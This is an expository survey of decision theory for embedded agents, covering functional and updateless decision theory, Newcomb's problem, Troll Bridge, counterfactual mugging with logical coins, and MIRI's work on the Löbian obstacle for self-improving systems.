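Someone outside the problem can solve it immediately by comparing an agent that outputs 5 with one that outputs 10. But whoever wrote the problem had already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and Demski and Garrabrant regard that separation as most of the work of solving it.

Functional decision theory represents this division in the agent's model of the world. It succeeds timeless decision theory, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2010. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the fullest account of the newer theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends it in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

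Their main test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she predicted the agent would take only B, and left B empty otherwise.

| | B is full | B is empty |
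|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by its effects. The agent can't change what is in the boxes, so the probability p that B is full is the same for both actions. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both, as the predictor expected, and usually leaves with $1,000.

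In functional decision theory, the agent's model contains a variable for the output of its own decision procedure. When a predictor has built an accurate model of that procedure, the variable affects both the agent's action and the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too.

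To compare its options, the agent uses a technique that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. The agent sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. A causal decision theorist does this to the physical action, which has no arrow leading to the prediction. A functional decision theorist does it to the output of the decision procedure, called D here, and picks the value of D with the highest expected payoff:

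- If D is "take only B", the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- If D is "take both", the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the agent takes only B.

Evidential decision theory reaches the same result by ordinary conditioning, since learning that one has taken only B is good evidence that B is full. The two theories disagree in the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is therefore evidence of cancer, so an evidential agent refrains even if it would enjoy smoking. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't predict or simulate anyone's decisions and there is no arrow from D to the cancer.

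Given the right graph, this method also solves the five-and-ten problem. Setting D to 10 makes the universe output 10, and setting it to 5 makes the universe output 5. The agent never conditions on an action it won't take, so the method works even if the agent already knows what it will do.

In another of the paper's problems, the trouble comes from the agent's beliefs about her own choice. Death, who predicts people perfectly, has told an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values her life at $1,000,000. Death will be waiting wherever she goes, so she should stay and save the $1,000. But if she follows causal decision theory and expects to stay, she also expects Death in Damascus and would rather flee. If she expects to flee, she would rather stay. Her beliefs settle only when she gives staying a probability of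 50.05%, which makes the two options look equally good. She would then refuse to pay a dollar for a truly random coin that gives her a real 50% chance of escaping, because she already calculates that she has about that chance.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, disputes that getting richer shows a choice was rational. It considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and maintains that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that functional decision theory has many serious followers in the rationalist community but few among academic decision theorists.

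### Which other facts change with the decision

The theory treats the agent's decision as a variable in its world-model, alongside variables for other logical facts such as the sum of 6288 and 1048. This is the environmental treatment, and it has a problem that doesn't arise for physical variables. If the decision procedure outputs "take only B", it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "take both" is a counterlogical. As with supposing a wrong digit of pi, logic alone can't determine which other facts to change along with the decision and which to leave alone.

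An exact copy of the agent in another room should clearly change with it, and a lesion shouldn't. The case is less clear if the predictor uses a ten-question personality test that is right 99% of the time. If the graph represents the test as a model of the agent's reasoning, taking only B is better by $979,000. If it represents the test as a correlation, like the lesion, taking both is better by $1,000. The agent knows all the relevant statistics but can't tell from them which graph is right.

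Another program might always reach the same decisions as the agent by a completely different method, and the proof that they always agree could be long. It is unclear whether the other program's output should change when the agent imagines deciding differently. The agent's own arithmetic raises the same question. Its procedure takes only B because 990,000 is greater than 11,000. To imagine a different output, the agent has to imagine either that the inequality is false or that the procedure ignores it.

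An agent that asks "what if I had used a different procedure?" still faces the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the predictor modelled the agent's actual procedure. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to imagine that procedure behaving differently, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

Their formula takes the graph as an input, and they say they don't know how to construct such a graph from observation and experiment, or whether Pearl's framework allows it. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to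 a different output.

That defence supports looking for a method, but mathematicians who suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false don't know whether their supposition is impossible, whereas an agent may be able to refute its supposition by reading its code. Until someone finds a general rule, whoever describes the problem has to supply the graph, so the agent gets the right answer partly because someone else drew the arrows.

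One proposed rule used the lengths of proofs. Suppose an agent wants to know what would follow if the trillionth digit of pi, which is actually even, were odd. It adds "the digit is odd" to the axioms and accepts any statement whose proof is much shorter than any proof that the digit is even. For example, it can quickly prove that a working calculator programmed to find the digit would display an odd one. All copies of a computation then change together, and the accepted proofs are too short to derive the contradiction.

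*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this rule fails. The agent supposes that it takes some action and infers that its search for a suitable proof succeeded, since only a successful search would lead to that action. The inference is valid, but it goes from effect to cause. Pearl's method prevents this kind of reasoning because setting a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it. The counterexample shows that researchers don't yet have a good equivalent of that cut for logical facts.

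### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent can go wrong even if it follows the chicken rule. In the story told in *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent's payoff will be −10.

In the simplest version, a dumb reason is an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs. The agent tries to prove what each action pays and takes the one with the highest proven payoff. This design avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent can still prove that the bridge will explode:

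1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing. Since the agent does cross, arithmetic can prove that too, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
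5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing really does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
6. The agent finds it, and wades through the stream.

If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the agent could have crossed safely. An agent that needs proof can perhaps be excused for staying off the bridge, because it can't prove its own logic is consistent. But the agent is certain that crossing would end in an explosion, as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

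An agent that uses probabilities makes a clearer mistake. Suppose it is certain of everything it can prove and follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing probability zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought crossing had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, crossing would be worth about 9.99998, so it should cross. But suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then wouldn't cross for the payoff, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and the agent refuses to cross however small it thinks the risk is. It would still refuse if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a point.

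Experience doesn't prevent this failure either. *Troll Bridge* states, though it omits the proof of this case, that an exploring agent that bases its choices on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, but eventually finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

A reader of the post argued that the agent's reasoning is sane. On this view, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which would mean its logic is inconsistent, so it should not cross. The reply compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it. The player can't know that a move is mad before working out where it leads, and might avoid a good move only because they always avoid it.

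In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes that the agent keep two numbers for each action, the expected payoff given that it takes the action and the payoff it would get if it did. He argues that the two should agree, because otherwise someone could make a Dutch book against the agent, but that the agent shouldn't calculate the second from the first. Suppose both are 10 for crossing. A proof that crossing pays −10 would lower the first number but needn't change the second. If the agent acts on the second, it would still cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof would then no longer make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply.

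Demski wrote that he had not yet built such a theory. A reader objected that a different troll could look for an inconsistency in whatever system produces the second number, and the same argument might then apply.

### Agents that don't have to respect logic

Kosoy responded by asking Demski for a specific scenario in which one of her infra-Bayesian agents would fail because it doesn't respect logic, meaning that it isn't certain of everything it can prove. Demski replied that he had no such scenario and wasn't claiming that these agents were defective. It wasn't obvious to him that Troll Bridge has any interesting counterpart for an agent that isn't required to respect logic.

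For a learning agent, the counterpart is a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous may never learn otherwise, since every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But an agent that starts out optimistic crosses because it expects a good payoff, gets one, and keeps crossing. The outcome depends on the agent's prior, whereas in the original problem the agent takes the stream whatever its prior. A harsher troll could also blow up the bridge when an agent crosses without a record of safe crossings, but then no agent could ever get across, so avoiding the bridge would be reasonable.

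Demski thought that such learning agents might well handle Troll Bridge, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them from good payoffs. He still wanted to know how they would do it, since he expects a highly capable learner to do something like logical reasoning internally even if its training algorithm contains no logic. This is the same disagreement about whether capable agents need logic. He didn't claim that alignment is likely to depend on explaining how such agents handle Troll Bridge.

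### Agents that predict themselves

In functional decision theory, somebody has to give the agent its graph. Other researchers put the agent inside its own hypotheses so it can learn how its actions relate to everything else.

It isn't obvious that an agent can fit among its own hypotheses. As Kosoy explained on AXRP (2021), if someone tells an agent what it is going to do, it may do the opposite. An agent also has to work with all its hypotheses at once, which takes more computation than any one of them, so it is too big to be one of them. She expects her incomplete hypotheses to help here too.

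Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015, offer another solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and may consult the oracle itself. Suppose a program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the random answer is correct. A fixed-point argument like the one for a logical inductor's prices shows that the oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

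No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, because such a program could also do Judge's job, which is impossible. But an agent with access to a reflective oracle can reason about other agents with the same access. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues used this to construct a set of possible environments large enough to include the agents who reason about that set. Each agent then gives the actual situation a probability above zero, which game theorists call having a grain of truth.

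In that work the agent was still separate from the environment it predicted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) removes this separation. It extends AIXI by replacing beliefs about environments with beliefs about universes, each of which describes how the agent and its surroundings behave together. The agent predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, and updates on both.

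An agent's action can therefore be evidence about other agents. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose an agent assigns 60% probability to universes where the other player runs the same program and so makes the same choice, and 40% to universes where the other player cooperates half the time regardless. Suppose also that the agent has no idea yet what it will do, so neither choice is evidence for one kind of universe over the other.

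| | Chance the other cooperates if the agent does | Chance the other cooperates if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that treats its choice as separate | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Agent that treats its choice as evidence | 80% | 20% | $800,000 | $201,000 |

The second agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate whenever it thought the probability that the other player was a copy exceeded one in a thousand.

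Meulemans and colleagues also explain why an agent would expect such similarities before seeing any evidence of them. Their universal agent, like AIXI, gives more prior weight to universes with shorter descriptions. The description of a universe with two copies of one program has to specify that program only once, so it is shorter than the description of a universe with two unrelated programs of the same size. They prove that under this prior an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. Unlike FairBot, the agent doesn't need to read anyone's source code, and nobody has to specify which other agents resemble it.

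Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents keep learning and changing, as long as the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the universe it is actually in. They use reflective oracles to build agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. They also prove that when such agents interact, each comes close to making the best response according to its own beliefs, an outcome they call a subjective embedded equilibrium.

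Since the agent treats its own action as evidence, it follows evidential decision theory. It therefore doesn't need a graph of logical dependence, but this brings back the smoking lesion problem. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent with the lesion would already have noticed its urge to smoke, so it would learn nothing new from smoking. Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, think this reply doesn't cover every such case.

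The theory also relies on the oracle for the calculations that make logical uncertainty difficult. Its agent is unsure which universe it is in, and therefore which program it is running, but can work out exactly what each hypothesis predicts, whereas Emmy knows her universe and her program but can't work out everything that follows from them.

Converging to the true probabilities means correctly predicting what will actually happen. An agent that has settled on defecting may predict every future round correctly and still be wrong about what cooperation would bring. Because it no longer cooperates, it gets no observations that could correct the mistake.

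## A bet that turns on a logical coin

An agent can know exactly what each of its actions would lead to and still disagree with its earlier self about which one to take. Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* in 2009. A predictor who never lies or errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears about the game when she tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, and the two will never meet again.

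| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, it costs $100 and gains the agent nothing. With warning, the agent could have bound itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Nesov's agent gets no warning, so it will pay only if its ordinary way of making decisions leads it to.

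An agent following causal or evidential decision theory would refuse to pay, according to *Counterfactual mugging*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where most of this debate took place. Paying can't change how the coin landed, and once the agent knows it landed tails, paying isn't evidence that the agent will get $10,000. Yet the same agent would accept the deal beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. An AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to rewrite itself, which that entry describes as inherently risky.

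Some philosophers don't think such cases count against a theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

Nesov's readers also imagined a rival predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. If the agent meets the rival with probability p, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better when p is below about 33%. The right policy therefore depends on which predictors the agent should have expected to meet.

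### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that pays. The agent is a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at various points. If the agent is unsure which program the world is, it gives weights to several candidates. It considers how they would run if its own program returned each possible output on this input, and it picks the output with the highest expected payoff.

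The agent never removes a world program or changes its weight in response to what it observes, so the approach became known as updateless decision theory. In the mugging, the heads and tails world programs each have weight one half. In the tails program, the agent's response to "tails" determines whether it loses $100. In the heads program, the predictor works out that same response to decide whether to give the agent $10,000. An agent that has just heard "tails" still gives the heads program half the weight, so it calculates that paying has an expected value of $4,950, and it pays.

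McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a later version in which the agent chooses a complete policy f, which lists an output for every possible input. For each policy, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum covers every possible history E of the world, U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of the history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy without using its input at all, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it received.

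Such an agent can still learn from evidence. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw and gets a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at first and 4/9 after drawing one red ball, which are the same probabilities that conditioning gives. The two methods differ only when the agent's response in one case affects its payoff in another.

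Like functional decision theory, Dai's theory requires a way to work out what would follow if the agent's program returned something it doesn't return. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called logical uncertainty an open problem. With an ordinary coin, the subroutine has to do little more than estimate the predictor's accuracy.

### Replacing the coin with a digit

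Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, she would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would hand over the $100 if the digit were even.

Under the environmental treatment, the digit is equivalent to a coin flip, so the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 and an updateless agent pays. Nesov thought the example should dispel the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

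Suppose the game is about the next digit, which is 5. The predictor has to find out what the agent would have done if that digit were even. An agent that checks the digit will find that it is odd, so she can't simply run the agent's program. Nesov's predictor edits the program first. If it contains a routine that calculates the digit's parity, she replaces the routine's answer with "even" and runs the edited program. If the edited program pays, the real agent gets $10,000.

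A reader objected that what a program would do if the digit were different depends on how this predictor edits the program, so the question has no objective answer. An agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to get the reward. The same reader asked how anyone would edit a program so that 0 became odd. Nesov replied that knowledge of a late digit affects very little else in a mind, so one can trace it and change it. Knowledge of the parity of 1 affects far more, which makes the edit harder, but he saw no difference in principle.

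The agent learns the result of a coin toss through a single observation, which the predictor can easily replace, but the parity of a digit may have no separate place in the agent's program. The problem would be easier if the predictor asked what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. Running the program on that message gives a definite answer, but an agent that checks the message will find that it is false.

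Another reader suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require any world with a different pi. When the agent's routine returns "even", either the digit is even or the agent is an edited copy that the predictor is testing. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as though it didn't know the digit. This makes the uncertainty environmental again, because the agent is unsure where it is rather than what pi is. But the argument works only if the predictor runs copies detailed enough for the agent to wonder whether it is one.

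### What an earlier self would have wanted

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) gives an argument for paying that doesn't depend on how the predictor works:

1. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program P, which will face the mugging with as much computing power as it needs. The AI gets whatever P earns.
2. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay on request.
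3. This decision amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half accepts the bet. So it makes P pay, even though P will be able to prove that the digit is even.

If an agent should always do what it would have committed itself to doing, then an AI that faces the mugging itself should also pay, even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need an unchanging "logical prior" that fixes how much weight it gives to each possible answer. P could not do better by making its payment depend on the digit, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, so the request already gives P all the information it could condition on.

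This conclusion is harder to state if logical uncertainty is a state of the reasoner. On that view, the probability of one half described an unfinished calculation. Once the agent finishes the calculation, it has a proof of "even" and no odd case to weigh against it. To pay, it has to act from an earlier state of its reasoning and specify which one.

In 2013, participants at a MIRI workshop looked for an agent that would pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit before accepting an ordinary bet on it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a solution that its author developed largely with Christiano. The agent gives weight to two theories, one that adds "the digit is even" to arithmetic and one that adds "the digit is odd". It draws random proofs from each, with short proofs more likely, and keeps the valid ones. To evaluate an option, it takes the valid proofs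 about that option's payoff, and the probability of each payoff is the share of those proofs that derive it. One of the theories is inconsistent, but if all proofs of a contradiction in it are long, the agent rarely draws one.

The agent chooses which program to run next, not a final answer. In an ordinary bet, the program "calculate the digit, then bet on the result" wins under both theories, so the agent runs it. In the mugging, "pay on request" earns $10,000 under one theory and loses $100 under the other, while "calculate the digit, then refuse if it is even" earns nothing under either. The agent therefore pays. But somebody had to choose the two theories and their weights. The workshop notes suggest that an agent inherits its logical prior from creators who couldn't calculate these things. That leaves open which of the creators' many gaps in knowledge the agent should inherit.

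### How far back to go

Dai raised this problem in 2012 in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. He asked whether, if agents should honour deals they would have made before knowing the millionth digit of pi, they should also honour deals they would have made before knowing the first digit, or before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

For example, suppose the predictor makes two offers that depend on the same distant digit, which is in fact even. In each offer, she asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, she would instead have paid any agent that would pay the $100 when asked. The amount in dollars would have been the last four digits of 123 × 9,918 in the first offer and of 123 × 9,919 in the second.

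An agent that hasn't learned to multiply would expect a reward of about $5,000 for either offer, so it would value paying at about 0.5 × $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450. But the products are 1,219,914 and 1,220,037, so the rewards are $9,914 and $37. Paying is worth $4,907 in the first offer and −$31.50 in the second.

| State the agent acts from | First offer | Second offer | Total value with the digit at 50% |
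|---|---|---|---|
| Early: can't multiply | Pays | Pays | $4,875.50 |
| Middle: can multiply but doesn't know the digit | Pays | Refuses | $4,907 |
| Late: knows the digit | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |

The early state's mistake costs little here, but if the predictor asked for $4,000 in the second offer, the early state would still pay, and the mistake would cost $1,981.50 on average.

An agent deciding from the middle state responds correctly to both offers, but that state exists only because multiplying these numbers is quicker than finding a distant digit. If the offers depended on the tenth digit of pi and the rewards took a week to calculate, the agent would know the parity long before it knew whether either deal was good. It would then have no past state in which it knew the rewards but not the parity.

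The agent could instead forget only the digit and keep the rest of its mathematics, but the definition of pi implies the digit, and so does the output of every working calculator. To forget the digit thoroughly, the agent would have to decide which other beliefs to give up, the same problem the predictor faced when she edited the program.

### Attempts to choose a starting point

A logical inductor's prices from past days can serve as the agent's earlier states. In one approach, policy selection, the agent chooses its policy for problem n using the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), and follows that policy whatever it learns later. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent uses the prices from about day 20 for its millionth problem. Prices for digits that the inductor couldn't predict by day 20 can still be near 50%, so the agent can pay when it should.

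Nothing guarantees that the prices from day 20 are good. If f grows more slowly, more digits stay unknown, but the agent chooses badly for longer, and if f grows faster, the agent learns the digit before it chooses. This is the same dilemma as with the early and late states, and nobody has a principled way to choose f.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a reasoner that starts without any axioms of arithmetic. This reasoner, a universal inductor, can be thought of as a logical inductor that never sees a theorem. It gives more weight to patterns with shorter descriptions. A short program generates all the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. After seeing the early digits, a powerful universal inductor therefore predicts the later ones correctly, even if it doesn't know that Peano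 arithmetic is true. The mugging requires uncertainty about what a program outputs, which is different from uncertainty about the axioms.

Researchers came to regard logical updatelessness as one of two main obstacles for agents that use logical inductors. The other is reasoning sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses both. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski asks whether solving the second obstacle would also solve logical updatelessness. If the agent had a trustworthy account of what it would have earned under another strategy, it could rely on that instead of its early opinions. But the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge show how hard it is to get such an account.

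Asymptotic decision theory applies to an endless series of problems. The agent compares many possible accounts of how its strategy affects its payoff, keeps those that come to match the payoffs it gets, and chooses the strategy that does best according to them. This approach does badly in the mugging with a digit. If the agent's estimates already include the digit when it is asked to pay, paying looks like a $100 loss with no offsetting gain.

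Averaging decision theory evaluates each policy by its average payoff over a training sequence of similar problems. If the sequence contains 1,000 muggings about different digits, half of them odd, paying earns an average of (500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100) / 1,000 = $4,950 per problem, so the agent learns to pay. If the sequence repeats one even digit 1,000 times, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse. In general, the agent learns to pay unless more than about 99% of the digits are even.

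So averaging gives the right answer only when someone supplies a suitable sequence. Jack Gallagher, who worked on the same problems, proposed a criterion that rules out this help. Under it, people should analyse a decision problem as part of a sequence but show the agent only the problem itself. The analysis needs a sequence because most of the theorems concern the long run. By this standard, an agent trained on a balanced list of digits hasn't solved the mugging, because whoever wrote the list had already decided which cases should count.

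Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, suggests how an agent might find relevant cases by itself. He uses an informal notion of logical time, in which a calculation comes later than the calculations it depends on. For example, a chess player thinks of moving a bishop, plays the game out mentally, loses, and chooses another move. The real game is logically later than the imaginary one. An agent can similarly work through smaller versions of its problem before it acts, including the same problem with less time to think. Demski argues that every game is therefore an iterated game in logical time, even if the players meet only once.

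In the mugging, the agent could play through games about digits that are easy to calculate. About half the digits would be odd, so if it compared complete policies, it would find that paying does better. But if it looked only at what happened after each request, it would find that every payment lost $100, because the rewards come in the other games, where it has nothing to decide. Demski describes a similar fault in agents built on logical inductors. They learn from many similar games but consider only the payoff of the current decision, and they get worse outcomes even for that decision.

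Treating a game as iterated doesn't guarantee a good result either. Two players who treat a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma this way can cooperate by copying each other's earlier moves. But game theorists have shown that almost any pattern of play can be stable in a repeated game, including one where both players nearly always defect.

### Should an impossible case count?

The main argument against paying is that an agent learns different kinds of things from coins and digits. A commenter on the 2012 post about logical priors explains that when the agent sees a coin, it learns which possible world it is in, while the other worlds remain as they were. By calculating a digit, the agent learns something about every world, since all working calculators will show the same answer. If there is no world where the digit is odd, nobody receives the $10,000, and the agent has given up $100 for nothing. The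 commenter tentatively concludes that the agent shouldn't pay.

Nobody receives the $10,000 in the original problem either, because Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and that practically no branch of reality contains the other result. The missing $10,000 is therefore a weaker reason to refuse the logical bet than it looks. Someone who pays in the original version because paying is the best policy needs a further reason to refuse when the bet depends on a digit.

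A symmetrical version of the game strengthens the case for paying. Whether the digit is even or odd, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the parity been different. An agent that pays in both cases always ends up $9,900 richer in the actual world, while one that ignores the impossible case always gets nothing. An agent can therefore have good reason to care how it would act in an impossible case, at least if the predictor has some definite way of working that out.

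Whether to pay also depends on who chose the digit. A predictor who knew that the 10,000th digit was even could have picked it to collect $100 from everyone who pays. If the agent thinks she did this with probability q, paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 − q × $100, which is positive until q reaches about 98%. With smaller rewards, a much lower q would make paying a losing bet. If she had tossed a coin to decide whether to ask for money when the digit is even or when it is odd, the game would be an ordinary counterfactual mugging again.

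Dai's bargaining problem makes paying look much worse. An agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the millionth digit of pi had been different, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple agent asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap, since each would have had a 50% chance of 10^20 units of what it wanted instead of a 50% chance of 10^10. If the paperclip agent accepts this argument, it gets no paperclips. Several people in the discussion that followed changed their minds, some more than once, and two ended by saying they no longer knew the right decision.

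Dai compares this to two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They can agree now on how much weight it should give to each person's goals, or let it settle the weights later, when it knows how easily it can achieve each goal. Weights fixed now may turn out to be badly wrong. But if they wait, whoever benefits from the new information may no longer have a reason to compromise.

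More recent discussion has also focused on bargaining, since few people expect a predictor to offer them a bet on a digit of pi. The concern is a commitment race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who commits to going straight before thinking about the other can force the other to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to act from an earlier state of reasoning than the other, when they know less, and if both commit to going straight, they crash.

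Even an agent that would refuse to pay may need a way to set aside what it knows. *Operationalizing FDT* considers inferring functional decision theory's graph of logical facts from the probabilities an agent assigns to combinations of those facts. This works only while the agent is unsure of the facts, because facts it knows no longer vary together. The post suggests returning the agent to a past state or erasing some of its logical arguments, but proposes no specific method for either.

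## Trusting a successor and the case for MIRI's programme

Unlike an updateless agent, which acts on the judgement of an earlier self that knew less, a system that can improve itself has to rely on a later self that knows more. MIRI gave this as a main reason for studying logical uncertainty. In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein describe a system considering a change to its own code. It has the full text of the new program but can't work out everything the program will do. Finding out how the program behaves over ten years might require running it for ten years, and the system has to decide before then.

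### A successor too capable to predict

Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract of their January 2015 MIRI report, a self-improving agent can reason about its smarter successors only in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

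Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves; if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and be good at it. An agent that reasons this way makes claims about all of its successor's actions, such as "every move it makes is one that its search rated highest", rather than about any particular one.

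People do the same with their own future selves. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone visiting a new city plans the driving route in advance but not each step on foot, and trusts their future self to work out the rest.

Standard decision theory can't describe this trust because it assumes logical omniscience. For a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what that self will do in every situation. MIRI's researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

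### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls a chemical tank and must never let the pressure exceed a limit. It can hand control to a successor that runs on faster hardware and finds proofs the parent would never find. Both use the same theory T, which consists of arithmetic and a description of the tank. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent reads the successor's code and reasons as follows:

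1. If the successor takes action a, then T proves that a is safe. The parent can establish this from the code.
2. The parent wants to conclude that if the successor takes action a, then a is safe.
3. To get there, it needs the principle "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle only for those actions that T already proves safe.

The parent therefore can't use the principle for actions in general, including the ones it can't assess itself. It would have to find the safety proofs in advance, which is the work it was building the successor to avoid. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

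Christiano and colleagues mention a fact about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that shows how narrow the gap is. For each finite selection of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the selection is consistent. ZFC can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite selection. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so if ZFC could infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

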